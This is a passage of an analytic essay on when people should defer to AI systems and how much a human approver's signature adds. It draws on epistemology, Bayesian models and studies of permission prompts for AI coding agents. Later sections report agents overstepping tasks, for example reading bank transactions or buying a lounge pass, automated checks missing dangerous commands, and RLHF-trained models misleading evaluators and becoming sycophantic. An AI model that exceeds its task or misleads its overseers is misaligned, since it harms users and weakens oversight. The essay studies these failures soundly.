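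Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* sets out when this applies. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. So Bocheński could have used a weather report if he had reason to think the instructor hadn't seen it. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* similarly argues that people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. In setting these limits, both papers mostly concede the objection they are answering.

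Katherine Dormandy objects that two independent reasons support a belief better than one, so a layperson who has her own reasons for agreeing with an authority should keep them alongside the authority's view. This is plausible, but it matters less for approval, because an approver who agrees with the system will sign either way.

Jennifer Lackey raises a more worrying objection. People who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists will choose their authorities by that community's standards. If they let those authorities' views replace their own reasons, they lose the means of finding out that they have chosen badly. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must really be better placed to know, but admits that this doesn't help people who have chosen the wrong leaders.

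Grundmann replies that preemption covers only reasons from the expert's own field, so a layperson can still appeal to logic, to other fields or to disagreement among experts. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can refuse, since she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them. But Grundmann accepts that it could be rational for her to believe the doctor if she lived in a community with no access to outside medical opinion.

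Grundmann also warns against rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people don't switch. So the feeling that a proposal is ridiculous is a poor reason for an approver to override it. But some approvers resemble Grundmann's isolated patient, which is hard for his defence to accommodate. A physician whose diagnostic system, second opinion and reference software all come from one developer has few outside sources that could expose a shared mistake.

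A third complaint is that replacing one's reasons leaves belief without understanding. Jäger's earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), criticises preemption as a "Hobbesian approach". Understanding a subject involves seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together. Good teachers therefore want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not just swap it for the teacher's word. Jäger and Dormandy add that if the layperson's reasons were good ones, she is worse off when she stops basing her belief on them.

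Grundmann replies that the layperson can believe the expert first and then try to work out why the expert is right. If her own reasoning regularly leads her to the expert's answers, she has become an expert herself. This order is reasonable for a student, but an approver with a queue of forms may never get to the second step.

Keren defends preemption by analysing trust. Trusting someone involves seeing a reason not to take certain precautions against them, so a parent who fills the house with hidden cameras does not trust the babysitter. Similarly, someone who weighs all the evidence again, just in case, does not trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees and that Keren has not shown when full trust is rational. Keren's analysis still helps explain required signatures, which are a precaution like the cameras. A hospital that requires one has decided not to trust the system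 completely, and whether that decision is sensible depends on which errors the signer can catch.

### Lange's four triggers

Lange gives several reasons to think preemption is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. Impressive statistics may lead users to assume that the system already accounts for whatever they know. The system may also shape what they read, which makes it harder for them to notice that they are relying on a bad source. And if it returns only a verdict, a doctor who has set aside their own reasons gets none to replace them.

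Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view on which users defer by default to a system with proven superiority, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of four triggers is present:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which testing has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
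- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Despite its name, this view is close to Grundmann's limited preemption. When no trigger is present, the physician defers, and her own reading of the scan makes no practical difference.

The account is useful to an approver only if she can detect the triggers while knowing less than the system. She can sometimes spot a domain mismatch with very little medical knowledge. If the developer tested the system only on adults and the patient is nine, she needs only the documentation and his date of birth. She is unlikely to notice a subtler mismatch, such as a strain of fungus missing from the training data. A general-purpose model may have no clearly defined domain to check against.

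A single physician seldom sees clear signs that a system is unreliable. Suppose the system errs in 5% of cases generally but in 15% of patients with weakened immune systems, and the physician sees 20 such patients a year. She can expect about three errors. But a system with a 5% error rate would make three or more errors in 20 cases about 8% of the time, so she could easily attribute them to chance. Across 2,000 such patients, the system would make about 300 errors rather than 100, and a hospital network that kept records would almost certainly notice the difference. Individual monitors may also check the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

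Disagreement is easier to see, but Lange's trigger requires it to come from a source about as reliable as the system. If the system is much more reliable than any available doctor, no doctor's disagreement qualifies, including the physician's own. Another AI's disagreement might, but software can compare the two systems' answers without the physician.

She has the best chance of correcting the system when she has evidence it did not consider. She can know about the laboratory's mix-up without knowing more medicine than the system, and she can check what information it received. Deciding how much the new evidence matters is harder. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on algorithm-assisted college advising, points to studies in which people often misjudged when to override an algorithm even though they had information it lacked.

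*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges who decided whether to jail defendants before trial. Some of them outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at finding useful signals in the additional information. The underperforming judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address was not particularly predictive of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests that extra information helps some people and misleads others, who may not realize they are being misled.

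Lange suggests that the user could instead give the AI the new evidence and ask for an updated assessment. For a physician who knows less than the system, this will often be better than weighing the evidence herself. But it changes her role, because she contributes a fact and the system still makes the diagnosis.

Lange claims that the account supports human control without relying on moral or political values, because someone has to notice the triggers and resolve conflicts. This shows that somebody or something should check the system, but not that the checker must be human or that the human on duty is able to do it. Software can compare a patient with the people in the tests, count errors and flag disagreements between systems. A person may be needed to supply evidence that nobody has recorded, but she can do that without having a veto.

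The triggers also don't settle whose answer to use after she has withheld deference. If the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% on unfamiliar patients, it would still be more accurate than an approver who is right 70% of the time. Lange's account therefore relies on the human overseer being capable more than it ensures that she is. Lange does say that few current systems qualify as authorities, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to detect the triggers. Accuracy has improved considerably since Lange wrote in 2025, but greater accuracy does not by itself provide the reliability checks.

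### What is left to approve

Under full preemption, the approver should always say yes. If the system is an authority on the best treatment, she must believe that the treatment it proposes is best, so she has no grounds for refusing it. Her signature is redundant because the patient would get the same drug without it, and waiting for it may even harm him.

This follows only for matters on which the system is an authority. A good record on fungal infections doesn't make it an authority on what the man wants. The physician could fully accept the diagnosis and still decline to sign because he has told her that he won't risk his kidneys.

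On Grundmann's limited version, or on Lange's account, she should say yes unless she has the right kind of reason to hold back. A form where she records only whether she agrees with the diagnosis doesn't bring out such reasons. It would be more useful to ask her what she knows about this man that isn't in his file, and to rerun the system with her answer before anyone gives him the drug.

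## When a less-informed view still improves the decision

A physician can prefer a diagnostic system's judgement to her own and still be able to improve on it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows how, using a mathematical theory of deference. The paper uses "expert" for anything whose probabilities deserve weight, so a diagnostic system can count as one.

### Experts who doubt themselves

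The traditional rule for deferring to an expert is Reflection, which requires a person to adopt exactly the probabilities that she learns the expert holds. Let π stand for her own probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set that the expert might have. For every claim q, Reflection requires

$$\pi(q \mid P = \rho) = \rho(q)$$

Reflection breaks down if the expert may be modest, meaning unsure that it is the expert. Suppose a hospital runs two diagnostic systems, A and B, which give different probabilities, and a physician wants to defer to whichever is better informed. A gives a probability of 80% to the claim that it is the better-informed system. If the physician supposes that A is better informed, she must give that claim a probability of 100%. But Reflection requires her to adopt all of A's probabilities on that supposition, including the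 80%. She can't do both, so Reflection rules out deferring to any expert that might have such doubts.

A popular repair, New Reflection, has the physician adopt the probabilities that the expert would hold after learning that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this lets her defer to a source she knows to be wrong. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and an "expert" always gives 80% to the wrong one. If this expert learned which probabilities it holds, it would know the right infection, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet the physician would do better to toss a coin than to let this expert choose the drug.

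Dorst and colleagues therefore begin with decisions. On their account, a person defers to an expert if, whatever decision she might face, she would rather have the expert's probabilities guide it than her own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

$$E_\pi(X \mid E(X) \ge t) \ge t$$

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and the left-hand side is the person's estimate once she learns that the expert's is at least t. If X is the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, and the physician learns that the system expects at least ten, she must also expect at least ten, though her estimate doesn't have to match the system's exactly.

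Total Trust allows for modest experts. Suppose the expert gives 90% to the first infection when the patient has it, and 80% to the second when the patient has that one. A physician who starts at 50% for each will become certain of the first infection on hearing that the expert gives it 90%, whereas Reflection requires her to adopt the 90% herself. But the expert is closer to the truth than she is in both cases, so she has good reason to let it decide.

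The rule has to cover quantities because trusting an expert on every yes-or-no claim is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. A person trusts the expert on every claim about which state is actual, including conditional claims. The bet is favourable on every set of probabilities the expert might hold, but on the person's own probabilities it has an expected loss of 0.26. A physician could likewise trust a system on each separate diagnosis and still have reason not to let it weigh up the treatments.

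Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if nobody can expect a better score by reporting an estimate other than their own. Expecting the expert to do better on one popular measure, such as squared error, doesn't guarantee Total Trust. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves the equivalence more directly, using a measure that resembles the approver's task. The measure scores a set of probabilities by the bets they would lead someone to wrongly accept or refuse, each weighted by the amount at stake.

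### Alice the forecaster

Most experts deserve deference on only some questions. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference. The local version of Total Trust applies the rule only to quantities that depend on those questions. It also requires the same for upper bounds, so if the expert's estimate is at most t, one's own must be too.

Trusting an expert on every question amounts to Reflection if the expert has no doubts about being the expert, but trusting it on only some questions does not. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, shows this with a weather forecaster called Alice. She always gives one of four forecasts, and her listener knows how often rain follows each.

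| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, the listener gives rain a probability of 40%. If he learns only that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, his probability rises to 75%, as Total Trust requires. If he learns that she said exactly 75%, it rises only to 70%, because she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%.

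Suppose someone offers him a bet each day that costs 72 and pays 100 if it rains. There are three ways to handle it:

- **He decides without Alice.** At 40% the bet is a bad one, so he always declines and gains 0.
- **Alice decides.** She accepts whenever her probability is above 72%. He gains 28 on the days she says 100% and loses 2 on average on the days she says 75%, which comes to 28/15 − 2/3, or 1.20 a day.
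- **He hears Alice and then decides.** He accepts only when she says 100%, and gains 28/15, or 1.87 a day.

He would therefore rather let Alice decide than decide without her, and would rather hear her and decide than do either.

He can trust Alice about rain and still correct her forecasts of it. If she would accept a bet on rain when she forecasts 75%, she would also accept it when she forecasts 100%. Letting her decide therefore means the bet goes ahead on both kinds of day, and overall it rains on 75% of them. Her overconfidence would make delegation a mistake only if the bet went ahead solely on days when she said 75%. That would be a bet on her forecast as well as on the rain, and he trusts her only about rain. If he trusted her about everything, he would have to let her take that bet too, and he could do so only if her 75% forecasts came true at least 75% of the time.

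Dorst and colleagues prove that local trust is equivalent to expecting better accuracy on the chosen questions. They also prove that being willing to delegate locally implies local trust, but they only conjecture the converse.

### Alice as a model of approval

Alice can represent an AI system that proposes bets, and the listener an approver who can veto them. The approver knows no meteorology, but his veto adds 0.67 a day because he knows how often rain follows each of Alice's forecasts. Under preemption, he would replace his 70% with her 75% and accept a losing bet.

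The approver refuses five out of every six bets on rain that Alice proposes. It rains on 70% of the days when he refuses, so most of those bets would have won, but he is still right to refuse them because a bet at this price has to win more than 72% of the time to make money. Anyone who judges an approver by how often the rejected proposals turned out to be sound will sometimes dismiss a useful approver.

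A veto can help only if the approver knows something that the expert's verdict does not screen off, or make irrelevant. In the example, the listener's knowledge of Alice's record is still relevant after she says "75%", so he has something to add. He would have nothing to add if he always took her stated probability as his own.

Once a hospital knows that the real probability is 70% when its system reports 75%, software can make the same correction an approver would. So an approver's knowledge of systematic errors is a weak reason to keep a human veto in the long run.

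### Where the gain disappears

If rain followed Alice's 75% forecasts exactly 75% of the time, the listener would accept every bet she accepted, and hearing her first would add nothing. With her actual record, his veto changes the decision only at prices between 70 and 75. When she forecasts 75%, they would both accept the bet at a price of 60 and refuse it at 80. Knowing about a real flaw in a system helps an approver only if correcting the flaw changes a decision.

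Mistakes by the approver can also use up the gain. Suppose he makes the wrong choice on a fraction e of the days when Alice proposes a bet, at random. His average gain is then

$$\frac{28}{15}(1 - e) - \frac{2}{3}e$$

When e reaches about 26%, this falls to 1.20, which is the result of letting Alice decide. Refusing a certain win gives up 28, whereas accepting one of the doubtful bets loses 2 on average, so one wrong refusal cancels out fourteen right ones.

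He also has to learn Alice's record before he can use it. To tell a true rate of 70% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence, he would need about 340 of her 75% forecasts, which would take nearly three years to collect. If he relied on his memory of a few weeks, he could easily correct her in the wrong direction.

Byun and Wilder (2026) model this kind of uncertainty in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. A human has her own estimate and receives another from an AI, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. If she knew, any new information in them would help her. Because she doesn't, she can be sure of benefiting only if the AI's errors differ enough from her own.

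The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, so that a system of known quality makes the first estimate and an approver of uncertain quality adds the second. Adding the approver's view is then guaranteed to help only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

Here θ is the truth and S is the system's estimate. δ is the smallest possible covariance between the approver's estimates and the truth, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the approver's errors and the system's. The fraction is the share of the variation in S that is noise. If an improved system cuts this share from a half to a tenth, the limit on shared error for a useful approver also falls to a fifth of what it was. As the system improves, an approver therefore has to be more independent of it to remain useful.

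Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's errors with the errors in 7,383 human forecasts of events and economic data. The correlation was 0.96, and combining the model's forecasts with the human ones did no better than a well-calibrated version of the human forecasts alone. On 43 survey experiments in social science, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the predictions reduced the squared error by about 3%. Telling GPT-5 to reason differently from people often lowered the correlation but made it negative in only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may err differently. But the forecasting result is a reason not to assume that humans and machines make different mistakes.

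An approver who intervenes only when she feels confident can still make decisions worse, even if her confidence is perfectly calibrated, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose she is 95% sure of pneumonia in each of 100 patients, and 95 of them have it. The system agrees with her about 94 of those 95, and correctly disagrees about the five who don't have it. She is right in only one of the six disagreements, despite being 95% sure in all of them.

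Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers will, in some circumstances, do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The exception is an override by someone who is certain and is never wrong when certain. This supports giving an approver the narrow job of catching obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high. To justify a wider veto, a hospital needs records of who was right when the approver and the system disagreed.

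### When the expert already knows what the approver knows

The gain also disappears if the system has all of the approver's information and uses it well, and the approver may then make the decision worse. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of combining two views as the value of the new information minus a penalty for combining them badly. The penalty they study comes from correlation neglect, or treating two views as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

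They treat the evidence as many small cues of equal value, and the human sees some while the AI sees others. They ask whether an AI helps a human, but the model can also show when a human helps an AI. Suppose the system has 60 cues and the approver has 20. The table shows how her input changes the squared error of the system's estimate, leaving base rates aside. In the last column, she weights each view by its number of cues, as if none were shared.

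| Approver's cues the system already has | Error if she combines the views correctly | Error if she treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 25% lower | 25% lower |
| 10 of 20 | 14% lower | 6% lower |
| 15 of 20 | 8% lower | 3% higher |
| 20 of 20 | no change | 12.5% higher |

When the approver and the system share 15 cues, she still knows five things the system doesn't, but her input makes the estimate worse because she counts the shared cues twice. Constantin and Grundmann warn against this mistake in the case of the scan.

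Under this model, an AI system that keeps gathering available evidence would eventually have everything the approver knows except what it cannot access, such as the look of a patient whom nobody has filmed. That remaining evidence can still be valuable. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. A much less accurate approver could also help in this case, provided her evidence was independent of the AI's.

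Hospitals can test whether a physician's judgment adds useful information to a risk score. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested this for emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The physicians' decisions were correct in 55% of cases, judged by whether the patient went on to need urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days after being sent home. Admitting only the patients who scored above 2 would have been correct in 66% of cases. It would have caught 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%.

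Accuracy alone therefore seems to favour the score, but the physicians appear to have used information it lacked. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients whose nine facts were identical, and who therefore had the same score. They then tested whether swapping the admission decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. A swap does so only when the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them needed admission. There were 44 such pairs, and the physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Had they known only the nine facts, they would have been right in about half. The physicians may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

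This is good evidence that a less accurate judge can know something that a more accurate one lacks. It doesn't show that the physicians should have had a veto over the score, since they might have overridden it too often. Alur and colleagues also note that the test doesn't account for any effect of the decision on the patient's outcome. A nine-item score is also easy to supplement. A current AI system that interviews patients could ask about blood thinners itself, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with all the information available to the system.

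### What the theory takes for granted

Dorst and colleagues' theory assumes that both the person and the expert have coherent probabilities, meaning ones that obey the laws of probability, but a language model's probabilities may be incoherent. If it gives histoplasmosis 70% and then 50% when the physician rewords the question, she has no single set of probabilities to trust. She can still treat each answer as a signal and learn how often the disease follows it, as Alice's listener does, but the theorem about letting the expert decide no longer applies.

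The theory also takes the domain as given. A manager can use it to work out what trusting an AI agent with supplier contracts would involve, but not whether the agent's record on software is a reason to trust it with them.

Finally, the expert decides for the person using the person's own goals, and reports its probabilities sincerely. If Alice earned a commission on every bet the listener accepted, she would have a reason to say 100% when she believed 75%. If she always did, and the listener kept accepting whenever she said 100%, he would take every bet she wanted him to, and his average gain would fall from 1.87 back to 1.20.

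## How much information a signature carries

The pharmacist who fills the order has not examined the man in the emergency department and relies only on the physician's signature. Many other people rely on approvals too. A patient hears that a doctor checked the diagnosis, a company runs code because an engineer accepted it, and a court reads the form years later. An approval is a useful signal to them only if the approver is more likely to approve good proposals than bad ones.

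### What a yes and a no are worth

An approver's catch rate, c, is the share of bad proposals she rejects, and her false alarm rate, f, is the share of good proposals she rejects. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drug orders from the diagnostic system are wrong. The physician refuses 40 of these and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so c is 40% and f is 10%. Of the 130 orders she refuses, 31% are wrong, compared with 7% of the 870 she signs. The pharmacist, who would otherwise put the chance of a mistake at 10%, should lower it to 7% when she signs and raise it to 31% when she refuses.

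Bayes' rule gives the general result. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a proposal is bad divided by the probability that it is good:

$$\text{odds of bad after a no} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{c}{f}$$

$$\text{odds of bad after a yes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

The fraction in each line is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the proposal is bad divided by its probability if the proposal is good. For this physician, the ratio is 4 for a refusal and two thirds for a signature. A signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information. This happens whenever c equals f, as with an approver who refuses a random tenth of proposals or one who never refuses.

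Because 1 − f is never more than 1, the second formula also means that an approval can lower the odds that a proposal is bad by at most the catch rate. If an approver catches 14% of bad proposals, her signature lowers the odds by at most 14%. Her refusals can still be strong evidence that a proposal is bad, if she hardly ever refuses good ones.

For a signature to be informative, several things have to be true:

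- The approver can tell good proposals from bad ones at least some of the time, so c is higher than f.
- Her errors are not the AI's errors. The pharmacist already knows that the system recommended the drug, so he needs to know how often she catches the mistakes that this system makes.
- She could have said no. If her department punishes anyone who delays an order, she may sign whatever the system proposes.
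- Nobody selected the proposal for its power to win her yes.

### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is an AI agent for programming made by the company Anthropic. For a long time it asked its users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle such requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

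Only 143 testers refused the dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well early and late in a session.

Anthropic also reports that, in everyday use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but they seem to scrutinise some requests more than others.

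These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they measure how often users reject requests, not what share of the bad ones they catch. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect approver would also approve 97%. Or suppose 30 of every 100 plans are bad and two users each reject 39. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 if it comes from a user who rejects 24 bad plans and 15 good ones, but is close to chance if it comes from one who rejects 12 bad plans and 27 good ones. The experiment is more informative because the vendor knew which commands were dangerous.

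The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when announcing that the automated check would become the default. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The 97% and the 39% come from ordinary users, not from the testers.

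Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the automated check is better than asking people to approve every step. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it also stops attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads.

### From catch rate to probability

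Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the experiment alone gives no likelihood ratio. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands too, a refusal gave no information about whether a command was safe. Everyday use provides a rough estimate of the missing rate. Users refuse about 3% of all prompts, so if nearly all prompts are for safe commands, the false alarm rate is also about 3%.

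Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. Of a million commands, 1,000 are then dangerous, and users refuse 136 of them and approve 864. They also refuse 29,970 of the 999,000 safe commands and approve 969,030. This gives

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{864}{864 + 969{,}030} \approx 0.89 \text{ in } 1{,}000$$

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{136}{136 + 29{,}970} \approx 4.5 \text{ in } 1{,}000$$

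So a command's approval lowers the probability that it is dangerous only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.89 in 1,000. Refusal raises that probability to about 4.5 in 1,000, which means users refuse about 220 safe commands for every dangerous one they stop.

The calculation assumes that users protecting their own files are as inattentive as the testers were, and that the dangerous commands they meet are as easy to recognise as the ones the testers saw. If users caught half of the dangerous commands, the risk would be about 0.5 in 1,000 after a yes and 16 in 1,000 after a no. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but changing it would barely affect the likelihood ratios as long as danger stayed rare.

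It also counts every refusal of a safe command as a false alarm, although the user may have had a good reason, such as thinking the command was the wrong way to do the job. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach.

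In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a short simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were about 10 times as likely to refuse an action that overstepped as one that was required (the likelihood ratio of a refusal). The chance that an action was out of bounds was 39% before a decision, about 21% after an approval and about 87% after a refusal.

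The table applies these rates to the earlier case in which 1 action in 1,000 is bad. The last row combines the automated check's 89% with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that false alarm rate for an earlier version of the check on the company's internal traffic.

| Who decides | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a no | Bad per 1,000 after a yes | Bad per 1,000 after a no |
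|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users (estimate) | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 10 | 0.43 | 10 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 0.4% | 220 | 0.11 | 180 |

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they faced only 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to make the call, but many people would welcome it. Leaving out that action raises their catch rate to 68%.

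### What a human adds to an automated check

If an automated check has already passed a command, a third party needs to know how much human approval adds. Anthropic's counts suggest that the testers' approval would have added very little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 that the check blocked, or 15%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If users also refused 3% of the safe commands that passed the check, their approval would lower the remaining risk that a command is dangerous by only about 2%.

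A person can undo an automated check by approving the actions it catches. In another part of Yan's study, an AI model sorted the 18 actions and passed ten to participants for a decision, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

However, the automated check does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in April on requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope or level of risk, and it missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Anthropic has strengthened the check since then, but its own earlier tests showed the same weakness. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example,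 a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Only the user knows what he meant, so his refusal could be very informative in such cases, provided he reads the prompt. Intent is the kind of thing an approver can know better than a system that knows far more about software.

### Inattention and ignorance

Anyone who read the commands in Anthropic's experiment with some care should have refused them, so the 13.6% figure reflects inattention more than lack of knowledge. A physician who cannot tell histoplasmosis from pneumonia, however, may read every word and still not know whether to sign.

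Inattention and ignorance affect a signature differently. Suppose an approver examines a share a of the proposals and approves the rest unread. When she examines one, she rejects it with probability d if it is bad and g if it is good. Her catch rate is then ad and her false alarm rate is ag, so the likelihood ratios are

$$\text{for a no: } \frac{ad}{ag} = \frac{d}{g} \qquad\qquad \text{for a yes: } \frac{1-ad}{1-ag}$$

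Her attention cancels out of the ratio for a refusal but not the ratio for an approval. If d is 80% and g is 4%, a refusal has a ratio of 20 whether she reads everything she signs or only 17% of it. But the ratio for an approval rises from 0.21 if she reads everything to 0.87 if she reads 17%, so her signature lowers the odds that a proposal is bad by 13% instead of 79%. An ignorant approver's d is close to g, so both ratios are close to 1 however carefully she reads. A third party should therefore take a careless expert's refusal seriously and discount her approval. He learns little from either answer if the approver is conscientious but cannot follow the proposal.

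Careful reviewers can still be inattentive to some types of action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't guarantee that people pay attention.

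An approver may also lack information because the approval prompt leaves it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that 31 of 290 reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, and reading the prompt more carefully won't reveal what that code does.

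In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. This is also common in Claude Code, where Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A third party who later reads that the user authorised an action may be seeing the effect of a setting chosen weeks before. In that case, the record carries none of the information an approval would, because no human decided on that action.

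### Approval as a training target

AI developers also use approvals as signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs or choose between them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because people mistake it for good. Training can therefore leave behind the kinds of bad output that people tend to miss. The share of bad outputs that an approver catches may then fall even though nothing about her has changed.

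Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selection for approval makes outputs worse. One of their results concerns a system that writes N drafts and submits the one with the highest predicted approval. Let g be 1 for a bad draft and 0 for a good one, and let U be the share of drafts that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N then changes the share of bad submissions by

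$$N \times \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

The covariance is positive if bad drafts are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. Suppose 10% of drafts are bad, but the average bad draft outscores 60% of all drafts because invented evidence is more impressive than real evidence. Choosing the better-scoring of two drafts then raises the share of bad submissions to 12%. If bad drafts usually scored poorly, it would lower that share. Selecting drafts for approval is harmless, and often useful, as long as the approver doesn't mistakenly rate bad work above good work on average.

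In their analysis, training similarly amplifies a bias that raters already have, such as a preference for answers that agree with them, but does not create one. The effect nearly disappears when the original model gives the same answer whatever the user seems to believe.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people. Wen and colleagues trained two models to satisfy automatic stand-ins for human judgement. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. All earned more for correct verdicts.

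Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely improved. Their catch rates fell in all three versions of the experiment:

| What evaluators judged | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Answers, reward model trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
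| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

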